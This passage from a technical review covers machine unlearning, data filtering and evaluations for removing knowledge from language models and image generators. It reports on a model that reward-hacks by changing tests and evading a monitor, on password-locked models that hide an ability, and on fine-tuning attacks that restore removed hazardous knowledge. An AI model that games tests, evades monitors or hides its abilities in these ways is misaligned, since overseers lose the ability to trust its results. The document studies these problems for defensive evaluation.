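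At every model size, switching a module off gave nearly the same result as never training on its subject, although the results at the two largest sizes come from only one model per method. The method did better than filtering when labels were missing. With labels on only half of the data, the model without the relevant modules predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model predicted them as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through.

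Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training stages, such as instruction tuning or RLHF, would strengthen or weaken the separation. A developer who releases the weights must first delete the modules, since anyone can switch on a module that is still in the file.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one's outputs

A developer may already have a finished model that learned the behavior. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested unlearning under ideal conditions. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its next-token probabilities almost exactly matched the oracle's on both Korean and English text.

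The bilingual model appeared from its outputs to no longer know Korean. The two models' outputs matched even after Korean text, so supplying a Korean opening would not have exposed the difference between them. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. They got the same result with a model that had learned all four arithmetic operations and an oracle that had learned only addition and subtraction.

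A new network with random starting parameters, trained to match the same oracle, relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

The two students differed only in their starting weights. Training to match outputs stops changing a network once the outputs match. The bilingual model could match the oracle by suppressing its Korean, which left most of the mechanism for Korean in place. The new network started from random weights and learned only by imitating the oracle, which had no Korean ability, so its training gave it no pressure to develop that mechanism.

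No oracle exists in practice, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They suppressed the behavior with one of three standard methods, then distilled each resulting model into a new network. These student networks resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

The teacher still matters, because a student also copies whatever remains of the behavior in the teacher's outputs. In the arithmetic experiments, the weakest teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best teacher. The weakest teacher's student was also less robust.

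Training a new network costs far more than an edit. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model and then repair it by distillation. The student starts from

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where θ_unlearned stands for the parameters of the unlearned model, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to give up. With α at 0, nothing changes. With α and β both at 1, the student is a new network. More damage destroys more of the hidden mechanism but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, this matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the compute, with labels for only 0.01% of the data. The language models had just 100 million parameters, so the saving at larger sizes is uncertain. But many developers already distill large models into cheaper ones, and for them it would cost little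 to unlearn the behavior first.

### How long the absence lasts

Later work undid filtering with far fewer fine-tuning tokens than the 305 million used in *Deep Ignorance*. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about one billion parameters. They then fine-tuned it on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This took 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

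They got a better result by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one step that made the most clearly medical of the removed documents less probable. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the model lost almost no general ability. The advantage grew with model size and was only threefold in their smallest model.

The table compares this with the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's internal values on unwanted text towards a random direction. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered.

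| Tokens needed to match an unfiltered model | Biology, 254 million parameters | Medicine, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering | 85 million | 0.10 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | |
| Filtering and suppression during pretraining | | 2.09 million |

The figures for document filtering differ by a factor of 850, and much of that gap is probably due to differences between the tests. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, so brief training on journal articles could teach the filtered model a style that the unfiltered one had not learned. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on the same kind of article as the test, so learning the style gave the attacker no such advantage. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions, which depend less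 on style. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate that made the attack fastest, and a slower attack would have made the filter look stronger.

A token count from one study is therefore a poor guide to how much training another model would need to recover the behavior. Comparisons within a study are more useful, and they mostly favor acting during pretraining, though by varying amounts. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, recovery took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, but 13 times as many after individual tokens were removed. In absolute terms, even Glarou and Jaggi's best result is weak protection against someone with a small collection of medical papers.

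### When to introduce safety data

Removing everything harmful can also make a model less safe. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Some models got safety data from the start, while the others trained only on safe text for the first 20%, the first 60%, or all of training. To make the safety data, the researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger and turned the worst pages into requests with refusals. One version also marked harmful text with a special tag.

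Before any fine-tuning, the models that never saw the safety data were the least safe under ordinary sampling, and those that first saw it after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics problems, introducing the safety data at 20% worked best.

When Sam and colleagues used the tag during generation, the best timing changed to starting at 0%, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. In this setup, the system drafts several continuations at once and drops those after which the model assigns a high probability to the harmful tag. Like other checks during generation, this protects only a hosted model.

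Models that started on safety data earlier were also trained on more of it in total, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. But quantity alone can't explain the results under ordinary sampling, because the models trained on the most safety data were not the safest.

Glarou and Jaggi also found that suppression was harder to reverse when it started late. In a model with 521 million parameters, suppression over the last 40% of pretraining made recovery take 16 times as many tokens as filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when they spread the same number of steps over the whole run. But the late start did more damage to biology, which they wanted the model to keep. They suggest that a network may need to develop separate representations of two subjects before training can suppress one without the other.

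### Rebuilding a behavior from context

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this limits even exact unlearning, which yields the model that training without the data would have produced. The paper concludes that developers will still need to filter content while the model is in use.

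O'Brien and colleagues asked models trained on filtered data 1,000 questions about dangerous biology. The models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breakers prevented this, so they complement data filtering, but no combination of defenses held up when the model was fine-tuned and also given such a passage.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the passage. Someone who has already found the answer in a paper gains little from a model that repeats it, but more from one that can combine twenty papers into a plan. For a hosted model, the limit can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave sensitive knowledge out of the model and connect it to a restricted database for trusted users.

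### Facts and dispositions

A model can also work out things it never read. One that can add can find 7 × 8 by adding seven eights, even if its training data contained no multiplication. It can't work out a password or the result of an unpublished experiment this way. So leaving material out of the training data works best for facts that nobody could infer from the rest of the data. Instructions for making a chemical are in between, since a capable model may be able to fill in a missing step from general chemistry.

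Dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive, are a harder case. To deceive someone, a model has to keep track of what that person believes, predict how a statement will change it, and write a false sentence that sounds true. It needs the same skills to write a novel, explain a fraud or correct a student's misunderstanding. A developer who filtered out all the training data that teaches these skills would make the model much less useful. Deception differs from these other uses mostly in when the model applies the skills, which is a matter of entry.

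The evidence so far fits this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that a model can show without such knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

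Gradient routing may be more useful here because it can separate a tendency from the skills it relies on. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve number puzzles by writing a short program and returning it with a test. The model could cheat by changing the test or the puzzle, and the monitor checking its work recognized only one kind of cheating.

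When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to another kind and used it in about 26% of its attempts. So they left the reward unchanged and added two sets of new parameters to the network. Attempts that the monitor flagged could change only one of the sets, which the researchers deleted after training. Before the deletion, the model used the cheat that the monitor recognized in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it hardly cheated, even in ways that the monitor could not detect, and the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

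Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding work that included cheating. After the deletion, the model did not cheat even when the prompt encouraged it to.

In both cases, the method kept the model from learning to cheat more often but did not remove its ability to cheat. The 8-billion-parameter model already cheated in 4.7% of its attempts before reinforcement learning began, and a model that can write a proper test can also write one that always passes. If someone supplied the first lines of such a test, the model could probably finish it.

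## Testing whether unlearning changed the continuation mechanism

When a behavior is missing after an edit, researchers on unlearning call it removal if the model has lost the content, and suppression if the model still holds the content but no longer produces it. Lowering the entry probability or raising the exit probability is suppression. Even a low content factor can be suppression if the parameters that hold the content survive and a little training reconnects them, as in the bilingual model that seemed to have lost its Korean.

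Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer, 1948, if the edited parameters would look the same in a world where the answer was 1949, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

I( U(θ) ; Y ) = 0

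where Y is the answer, θ stands for the parameters after training, U is the unlearning method and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Nobody can check this directly, because it would take many models trained on each version of history.

Evaluators therefore rely on indirect evidence. From least to most demanding, they can ask ordinary questions, draw many samples, measure the probability of the removed content after a supplied opening, read the network's internal values, or retrain the model briefly. Most edits turn out to suppress the content. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work up to mid-2026 and found that none of the three families of methods it reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the material.

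### Ordinary questions

The cheapest test is to ask about the removed subject and count the correct answers. The count reflects entry, staying and content together.

An edited model passes if it scores about the same as a model that never learned the material, and that score is rarely zero. TOFU, a common benchmark, consists of questions about 200 invented authors. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports that a model retrained without the 1% of authors to be forgotten still gave the correct answers about them an average probability of 0.166, presumably because many answers are easy to guess from the question. A score far below such a baseline does not show better forgetting. A model that gets 5% on four-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%, must still contain information about which answers are correct.

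A model can also score low in one format and high in another. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve methods and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates their success. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a short addition to the prompt brought out the right answer. It applied RMU and NPO, a method that trains against the unwanted answers, to the same 7-billion-parameter model. Both methods seemed to reduce the model's knowledge slightly when it had to choose between four letters. When it had to write the answer out, RMU reduced the success rate for biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

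Test results can also depend on the language of the questions. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others and can even reinforce harmful content across languages. A model that an edit has broken passes every test of this kind, so an evaluator also has to measure general ability.

### Many samples instead of one

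Evaluators often record only the model's most probable answer. If the removed answer has a probability of 2%, it may never appear in such a test, but 100 random samples will include it at least once 87% of the time. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) evaluates a model by its whole distribution of answers.

Sampling also reflects all three factors together, but it can detect much smaller values. The model passes if the upper confidence limit on its rate is below the developer's threshold.

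The test should use many questions and sample each one many times. Suppose two models both produce removed content in 1% of samples. The first does so with probability 1% on every question, while the second always does so on one question in a hundred and never on the rest. With a single sample per question, they look the same. But a user who keeps retrying can eventually get all the removed content from the first model and only a hundredth of it from the second.

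The evidence that a model knows an answer is how much more often it gives that answer than a model that never learned it. A single correct sample is not enough, because 100 random guesses among four options will almost always include the right one, and the user will not know which of the 100 to believe. A rate of zero does not prove removal, since the model may still enter the behavior extremely rarely.

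### The probability of the removed content

An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can set entry and measure the later factors without generating anything. The evaluator supplies the question and a neutral opening, one that starts an answer but gives none of it away, such as "The treaty dates from the year". The score for an answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ is then

(1/n) × Σ_t log P( a_t | question, opening, a₁, …, a_{t−1} )

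This takes one pass through the network per answer.

The test should compare the right answer's probability with that of wrong answers of the same kind. In an invented example, the right year has a probability of 0.60 before an edit and a typical wrong year has 0.01. After the edit, the figures are 0.02 and 0.001. The right year is still 20 times more probable than a typical wrong one, so anyone who compared the candidates could pick it out, even though its 30-fold drop in probability looks like forgetting. The model passes if right answers are no more probable relative to matched wrong ones than they are in a model that never learned them.

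The same probabilities can distinguish an edit that makes the model exit the behavior from one that damages the behavior's content. Suppose that after the opening, the edited model gives 0.90 to words that begin a refusal and 0.06 to the correct continuation. The correct continuation then has a 60% share of the 0.10 left for staying in the behavior. If its share was also 60% before the edit, the edit raised the probability of exiting and left the content unchanged. This test only works if the evaluator knows which words begin an exit.

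The score can be misleadingly low if the model has moved its probability to a paraphrase, since it covers only one wording, and misleadingly high if the opening hints at the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend also using a stricter measure, the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly. If a short prompt produces a long text, most of the text must have come from the model. A high ratio after unlearning is therefore strong evidence that the unlearning failed. A low ratio is inconclusive, because a model can retain a fact without reproducing any particular sentence about it.

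### Reading internal states

A linear probe can show that a network still computes something it no longer outputs. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a very small language model to recall a secret and then applied five published unlearning methods. Four stopped the model from producing the secret. After all five, a probe still distinguished memorized text from similar text with perfect accuracy.

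In a version with nine secrets, they trained the model to imitate one that had never memorized any. Its probability of recalling a secret fell to about 0.00003, but the probe still scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the model it imitated. This agrees with what Lee and colleagues found in their bilingual model.

Such a probe detects that a passage is memorized, which is different from the model being able to continue it. Rupa and Andy showed this in Pythia-70M, a small pretrained model that can recite several software licenses. At one layer, they deleted the direction in the internal values that the probe was reading. The probe's lead over its control at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, yet the model still recited the licenses nearly as well as before. So a probe measures whether information that the continuation mechanism might use is still available, rather than the content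 factor itself.

The edited model passes if a newly trained probe does no better on it than on a model that never learned the material. Three errors are easy to make here:

- **Taking structure for memory.** In a Pythia-70M with random parameters, which had learned nothing, the probe's average lead was still 0.19, against 0.32 in the trained model.
- **Taking a reversed probe for an empty one.** One edit left a probe with an accuracy of 0%, which looks like complete erasure. But a probe that is always wrong about two classes is always right once someone swaps the labels.
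- **Using too few texts.** After correcting for reversal, Rupa and Andy found accuracies between 86% and 100% in edited versions of Pythia-70M. They had only seven memorized texts, and with shuffled labels the best of five layers reached 93% in about one trial in twenty. For that model, the probe results are weak evidence either way.

A probe that finds nothing does not prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models edited with RMU, even though people have extracted the knowledge from such models with prompts. RMU scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted subject, so a probe that reads them finds little, whatever the parameters still hold. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues argue for inspecting the parameters directly, and they translate parts of them into the words those parts make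 more likely.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Retraining can reveal content that an edit has blocked, because it changes the parameters that block it. The simplest test is to train the edited model on the removed material and count the steps until the behavior returns. The count is hard to interpret, since the training data contain the answers and nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. We also can't tell from a quick return which factor changed, for the reasons given in the discussion of adaptation speed.

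To avoid giving away the test answers during retraining, Deeb and Roger apply unlearning to a set of facts that cannot be inferred from one another. They then split the set into a part T for retraining and a part V for testing. If the edit only made the model withhold the facts, retraining on T should bring back the answers to V too. If the edit removed the facts, retraining on T does not help with V, because T contains no information about V.

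The experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from an exam benchmark, hazardous knowledge, and the birthdays of invented people. Each set had five parts of 157 facts, four for T and one for V. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so that success would not depend on one format. The experiments tested three unlearning methods (RMU, training against the facts, and training on wrong answers) at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

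Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the edited model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% under every method. This slightly overstates the recovery, because the rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70%, random guessing would score 25%, a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from 25% to 70%. Even allowing for guessing, most of the information had clearly survived.

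The result was different for the birthdays, which the model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning before the unlearning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is about what guessing would produce if the original model had learned nearly all the birthdays, but RMU still had a high recovery rate. An earlier version of the experiment had found that the facts could be recovered, but Roger explains in a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* that the data had contained the same names with different birthdays. With the error fixed, two of the methods seemed to have removed the facts.

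Unlearning may therefore look more effective on recently added facts than on facts from pretraining. Many benchmarks, including TOFU, use invented facts that researchers first teach the model. One set of birthdays is weak evidence for a general rule, but a developer who wants to remove knowledge learned in pretraining should test unlearning on that kind of knowledge.

To check that the design can detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew would still contain the facts after unlearning. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

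The test can still miss hidden facts if an edit hid each one in a different part of the network, because training on T might then not restore the facts in V. The test also can't measure the removal of a skill such as programming, because training a model on some programming problems teaches it to solve others.

### Retraining as a bound on other methods

Testing a model with prompts shows only what those prompts bring out, and a better prompt might bring out more. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues asked whether altering the model gives a safer estimate of what it can do. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved copies at different stages of each, which gave them 65 edited models. They tested each model with five ways of searching for prompts and six ways of altering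 the model.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat prompts developed separately by the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. This pattern comes from one family of models and is not proof, but it means a retraining test usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, erring on the high side. The test is informative even for a hosted model that outsiders cannot retrain.

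The table gives accuracy on four-choice biology questions for the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

| Model | Before any attempt at recovery | Best prompt | Best change to the model | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
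| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Someone who tested circuit breakers only with prompts would have concluded that they had removed the knowledge. Each fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. As with Orgad and colleagues' pruned models, so little training could hardly have taught the knowledge from scratch.

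Later work has found the same weakness elsewhere. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) lists recent studies in which forgotten knowledge returned after the model was trained on harmless data or on material it was supposed to keep. In one of them, by Bakman and colleagues (2026), a single fine-tuning step restored the knowledge.

### When a broken model looks robust

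TAR resisted retraining better than the other methods in the table, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. Ataee and Triantafillou show how often resistance to retraining can be confused with general damage to the model. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, again to remove hazardous knowledge, and retrained eleven of the resulting models with the same budget.

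They also measured how much each method had changed the network. For every parameter, they averaged the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on those texts are to that parameter. They compared these sensitivities before and after the edit for text about the removed subject, related subjects and general topics. The eleven models fell into three groups.

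| Change in sensitivity | Models | Accuracy regained by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none on the removed subject | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 percentage points |
| Large on the removed subject, small on general text | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Large on general text | 3 | 0 to 1.2 points |

Every model that had lost the knowledge and still worked regained some of it. Six models regained almost nothing, but none of them was a success. Three had lost hardly any accuracy on the removed subject, and the other three were so badly damaged that they scored at chance on it and did much worse on general questions too.

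Low recovery is therefore a good sign only if the edit first lowered the model's performance on the removed subject and left its general ability intact. Two standard accuracy tests can establish both. The sensitivity measure gives some information about where the edit acted, but Ataee and Triantafillou stress that it does not show whether the knowledge is gone.

### Calibrating on models that hide a known ability

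A retraining test that finds nothing may have been too weak, so the evaluator needs a model known to have a hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a capable model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password restores the full ability, so the training changed only access to it.

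They then tried to restore the ability without the password:

- For programming and mathematics, where answers are long, fine-tuning on a single good answer often restored most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains so little information.
- Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.
- With no good answers to learn from, reinforcement learning often worked, but only if the locked model already succeeded now and then. It did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated one that almost never solved a problem.
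- For explanations of errors in code, fine-tuning on reference answers never restored the full ability, however many examples they used.

So retraining with poor or too few examples can fail to bring back an ability that is certainly present. To check for this, an evaluator can lock the behavior in a copy of the reference model and then apply the planned retraining. If the ability does not come back, the test provides no evidence about the edited model.

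Password-locked models may be too easy a check. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they trained the hidden ability to be strong, which may make it easier to bring out than an ability hidden for other reasons. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. A retraining budget just large enough to unlock a fine-tuned model is therefore too small for testing unlearning.

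### Recovery or fresh learning?

Retraining can teach a model new behavior, so a behavior that appears afterwards may not have survived unlearning. Feng and colleagues conclude from this and related problems that existing evaluations are inconclusive and can overstate or understate how well unlearning worked.

Their clearest evidence comes from Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, which therefore could not have been trained on its invented authors. They fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about the rest. Its accuracy improved significantly, so something in the way the questions were written must have revealed the answers. Holding out part of the data is therefore not enough to rule out fresh learning.

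A prompt can also carry information. Feng and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits would account for the score an earlier prompt search achieved on some 1,300 biology questions. These figures suggest that the prompt had room for the answers but do not prove that it held them. To test the idea, they optimized a prompt on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that had memorized the exam, then gave it to the original model. The original's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

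Three controls meet most of this objection:

- **A model that never learned the material.** It goes through the same retraining, and whatever it gains is fresh learning. Deeb and Roger did this with their birthdays, and the best accuracy such a model reached was 31.2%, a little above the 25% from guessing.
- **Independent held-out items.** They keep the training data from containing the answers, and the never-trained model shows whether they are as independent as they seem.
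- **Equal budgets.** The edited model, the reference model and the control get the same data, number of steps and choice of learning rates. The evaluator should also choose the best learning rate on different questions from those used for the final score, since picking the best of many runs raises every figure a little.

With these controls, the share of the lost knowledge that came back is

(edited − control) / (reference − control)

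where each term is the accuracy on held-out items after retraining.

A large model seldom has a control that was never trained on the subject, because developers rarely train a second large model just to leave a subject out. A smaller pair of models, one of them trained on data without the subject, can serve instead, as can a set of invented facts in the same format as the real ones. If the edited model also improves on the invented facts after retraining, the retraining has taught it to guess better.

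New learning cannot easily explain the fastest recoveries. Feng and colleagues cite a case in which RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on five examples of other, permitted material raised it to 62.4%. Five examples cannot contain the answers, but they might restore only the ability to choose the letter of the right answer. When Feng and colleagues scored retrained models by the probability of the answer's text instead of its letter, accuracy did not recover in the same way, particularly after NPO.

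The evaluator should therefore measure recovery in several formats, including free writing, and state how much information the test itself could have given the model. Retraining separately on the removed subject and on unrelated text also helps, since Pal found that a model can be much more vulnerable to one than to the other.

### From a pattern of results to a factor

No single test identifies which factor changed, but the tests together narrow down the possibilities. In the table, "low" means no higher than in a model that never learned the behavior, and the retraining column compares the edited model with that same baseline.

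| Ordinary questions | Opening supplied | After brief retraining | General ability | Most likely change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | Nothing to regain | Intact | None |
| Low | As before | Returns | Intact | Entry |
| Low | Mostly turns back, but the content stays probable if exits are left out | Returns | Intact | Entry and exit, or exit alone |
| Low | Low, even if exits are left out | Held-out items return well beyond the control | Intact | Content suppressed, with much of the mechanism still in the parameters |
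| Low | Low, even if exits are left out | No better than the control | Intact | Content removed, as far as the test can detect |
| Low | Low | No better than the control | Badly damaged | The whole model, so the test shows nothing about the behavior |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has trained a model to unlearn a set of laboratory facts and wants to release its parameters. The developer also has a control model that never learned the facts and a copy of the reference model that hides them behind a password. The unlearned, control, password-locked and reference models all get the same retraining on 2,000 of the facts and take a four-choice test on 500 others.

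| | Reference | Edited | Never learned | Locked copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct free answers | 62% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Average probability of the right answer, opening supplied | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Held-out test before retraining | 70% | 26% | 27% | 27% |
| Held-out test after retraining | 72% | 58% | 31% | 69% |
| General knowledge | 68% | 67% | 67% | 68% |

The edited model shows no sign of the facts in the first three rows, but neither does the locked copy, which still has all of them. After retraining, the edited model gains 32 points, while the control gains only 4, through new learning or better guessing. The share recovered is (58 − 31) / (72 − 31), or 66%. With 500 questions, chance variation in the difference between the edited model and the control is about 3 points, so the 27-point gap is too large to be chance. The edited model's general knowledge is intact, so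 the model is not broken, and the locked copy's recovery shows that the retraining was strong enough to bring back suppressed facts.

The edit suppressed the content but left about two thirds of it easy to recover. That might be good enough for a hosted model that only the operator can retrain, if searches for prompts that elicit the content also find little. It is not good enough for releasing the weights. If the edited model had reached only 33% after retraining, its lead over the control would have been smaller than the chance variation. The developer could then report that this amount of retraining recovered nothing measurable, but would have to state the amount, because more retraining might recover something.

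## A worked case: erasing concepts from image generators

Developers of image generators must choose among the same factors when they want a model to stop producing a painter's style, a person's face or nudity. Concept erasure means editing a trained generator so that it no longer produces such a concept.

### How a prompt guides a picture

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, is a diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the picture called a latent. It starts from a latent of random noise. At each of about 50 steps, a network estimates the noise in the current latent, and the program removes part of it. A decoder turns the finished latent into a picture. The prompt affects the estimates through cross-attention layers, which relate each part of the latent to the prompt's words.

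To make the picture follow the prompt closely, the network makes two estimates at every step, one with the prompt (ε_c) and one without (ε_u). *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) gives the formula that combines them:

noise estimate = ε_u + s × (ε_c − ε_u)

The number s multiplies the difference that the prompt makes, and is commonly set to 7.5. If ε_u is 0.40 at some point in the latent and ε_c is 0.44, the program uses 0.40 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.70.

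The term in brackets, called guidance, determines whether the picture develops into a church or a golf ball. Once a church starts to form, the windows and spire come from the learned image distribution, which is what the model has learned about how pictures look. So guidance corresponds roughly to entry, and the learned image distribution to the continuation mechanism.

This mapping is an interpretation. Guidance acts at every step, so no single step is the entry. An edited model can still steer away from a half-formed church late in the process, so guidance also affects staying.

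### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways in which an edit can work. In avoidance, the edit interferes with guidance, so that the word "church" leads elsewhere although the model could still draw a church. In destruction, the edit makes churches less probable even without a prompt. Bayes' rule puts the two in separate factors:

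P(picture | prompt) ∝ P(picture) × P(prompt | picture)

Destruction lowers the first factor on the right for pictures of churches. Avoidance changes the second, which is the one that guidance strengthens.

They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects, such as churches, parachutes and French horns, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol. Three of the methods are enough to show the range:

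- UCE (Unified Concept Editing) uses a formula to rewrite cross-attention weights, so that the concept's name acts like an empty prompt.
- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on 500 pictures of the concept, which makes such pictures less probable.
- STEREO alternates between searching for text that brings the concept back and training against that text.

### Letting another model start the picture

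Either kind of edit can keep churches out of pictures made from plain prompts. To tell the two kinds apart, Lu and colleagues had the original model run the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finish the picture. This partial completion is a forced-entry test, like supplying the first words of a chatbot's answer.

The table gives the share of pictures in which an image classifier recognized the erased object. For the "learned word" column, Lu and colleagues optimized the internal code of an invented word on 100 pictures of the concept, then used that word in the prompt. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on pictures of other concepts, which the edit should not have affected.

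| Method | Plain prompt | 5 steps supplied | 10 steps supplied | Learned word | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
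| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

(ESD-x and ESD-u fine-tune the model to steer away from the concept, in the cross-attention layers and outside them respectively. RECE extends UCE, and the task vector method moves the parameters away from those of a copy trained to produce the concept.)

In the partial-completion test, the unedited model produced the object in 78.0% of pictures. UCE did so 80% as often as the unedited model, and gradient ascent only 4% as often. This difference barely shows with plain prompts. ESD-u and gradient ascent produce the object at similarly low rates on those, 1.0% and 0.6%, but in the partial-completion test ESD-u produces it more than eleven times as often as gradient ascent.

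STEREO has the best score on plain prompts, and after five supplied steps it is only about two points worse than gradient ascent. But after ten supplied steps, it completes more than a fifth of the objects. Evaluators should therefore vary the number of supplied steps, as they should vary the length of the opening when testing language models.

The more steps the original model runs before the edited model takes over, the more of the concept is already in the picture. If the original model ran 49 of the 50 steps, any edited model would produce a church, because the picture would be nearly finished. The proper control is to have a model that never learned the concept finish the same pictures. Without that control, the low score for gradient ascent at least shows that ten steps by the original model do not determine the result by themselves.

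Lu and colleagues also tried adding extra noise at every step, without using the original model. This brought the object back in 21.9% of cases for UCE and 27.7% for ESD-u. But they kept the best of 24 pictures for each prompt, so some of the increase may come from repeated tries.

### Why inpainting is harder to read

In another test, Lu and colleagues blanked out the middle of pictures of the erased concept and had the edited model fill in the missing part. The classifier recognized the object in 69.1% of the pictures for UCE, 61.7% for gradient ascent and 77.7% for the unedited model. On their own, these figures would suggest gradient ascent removed very little.

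But the hole was 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture, so about 81% of the original remained visible. A classifier can often recognize a church from its spire and outer walls, whatever fills the middle. An evaluator could measure this effect by scoring the same pictures with the hole filled in gray.

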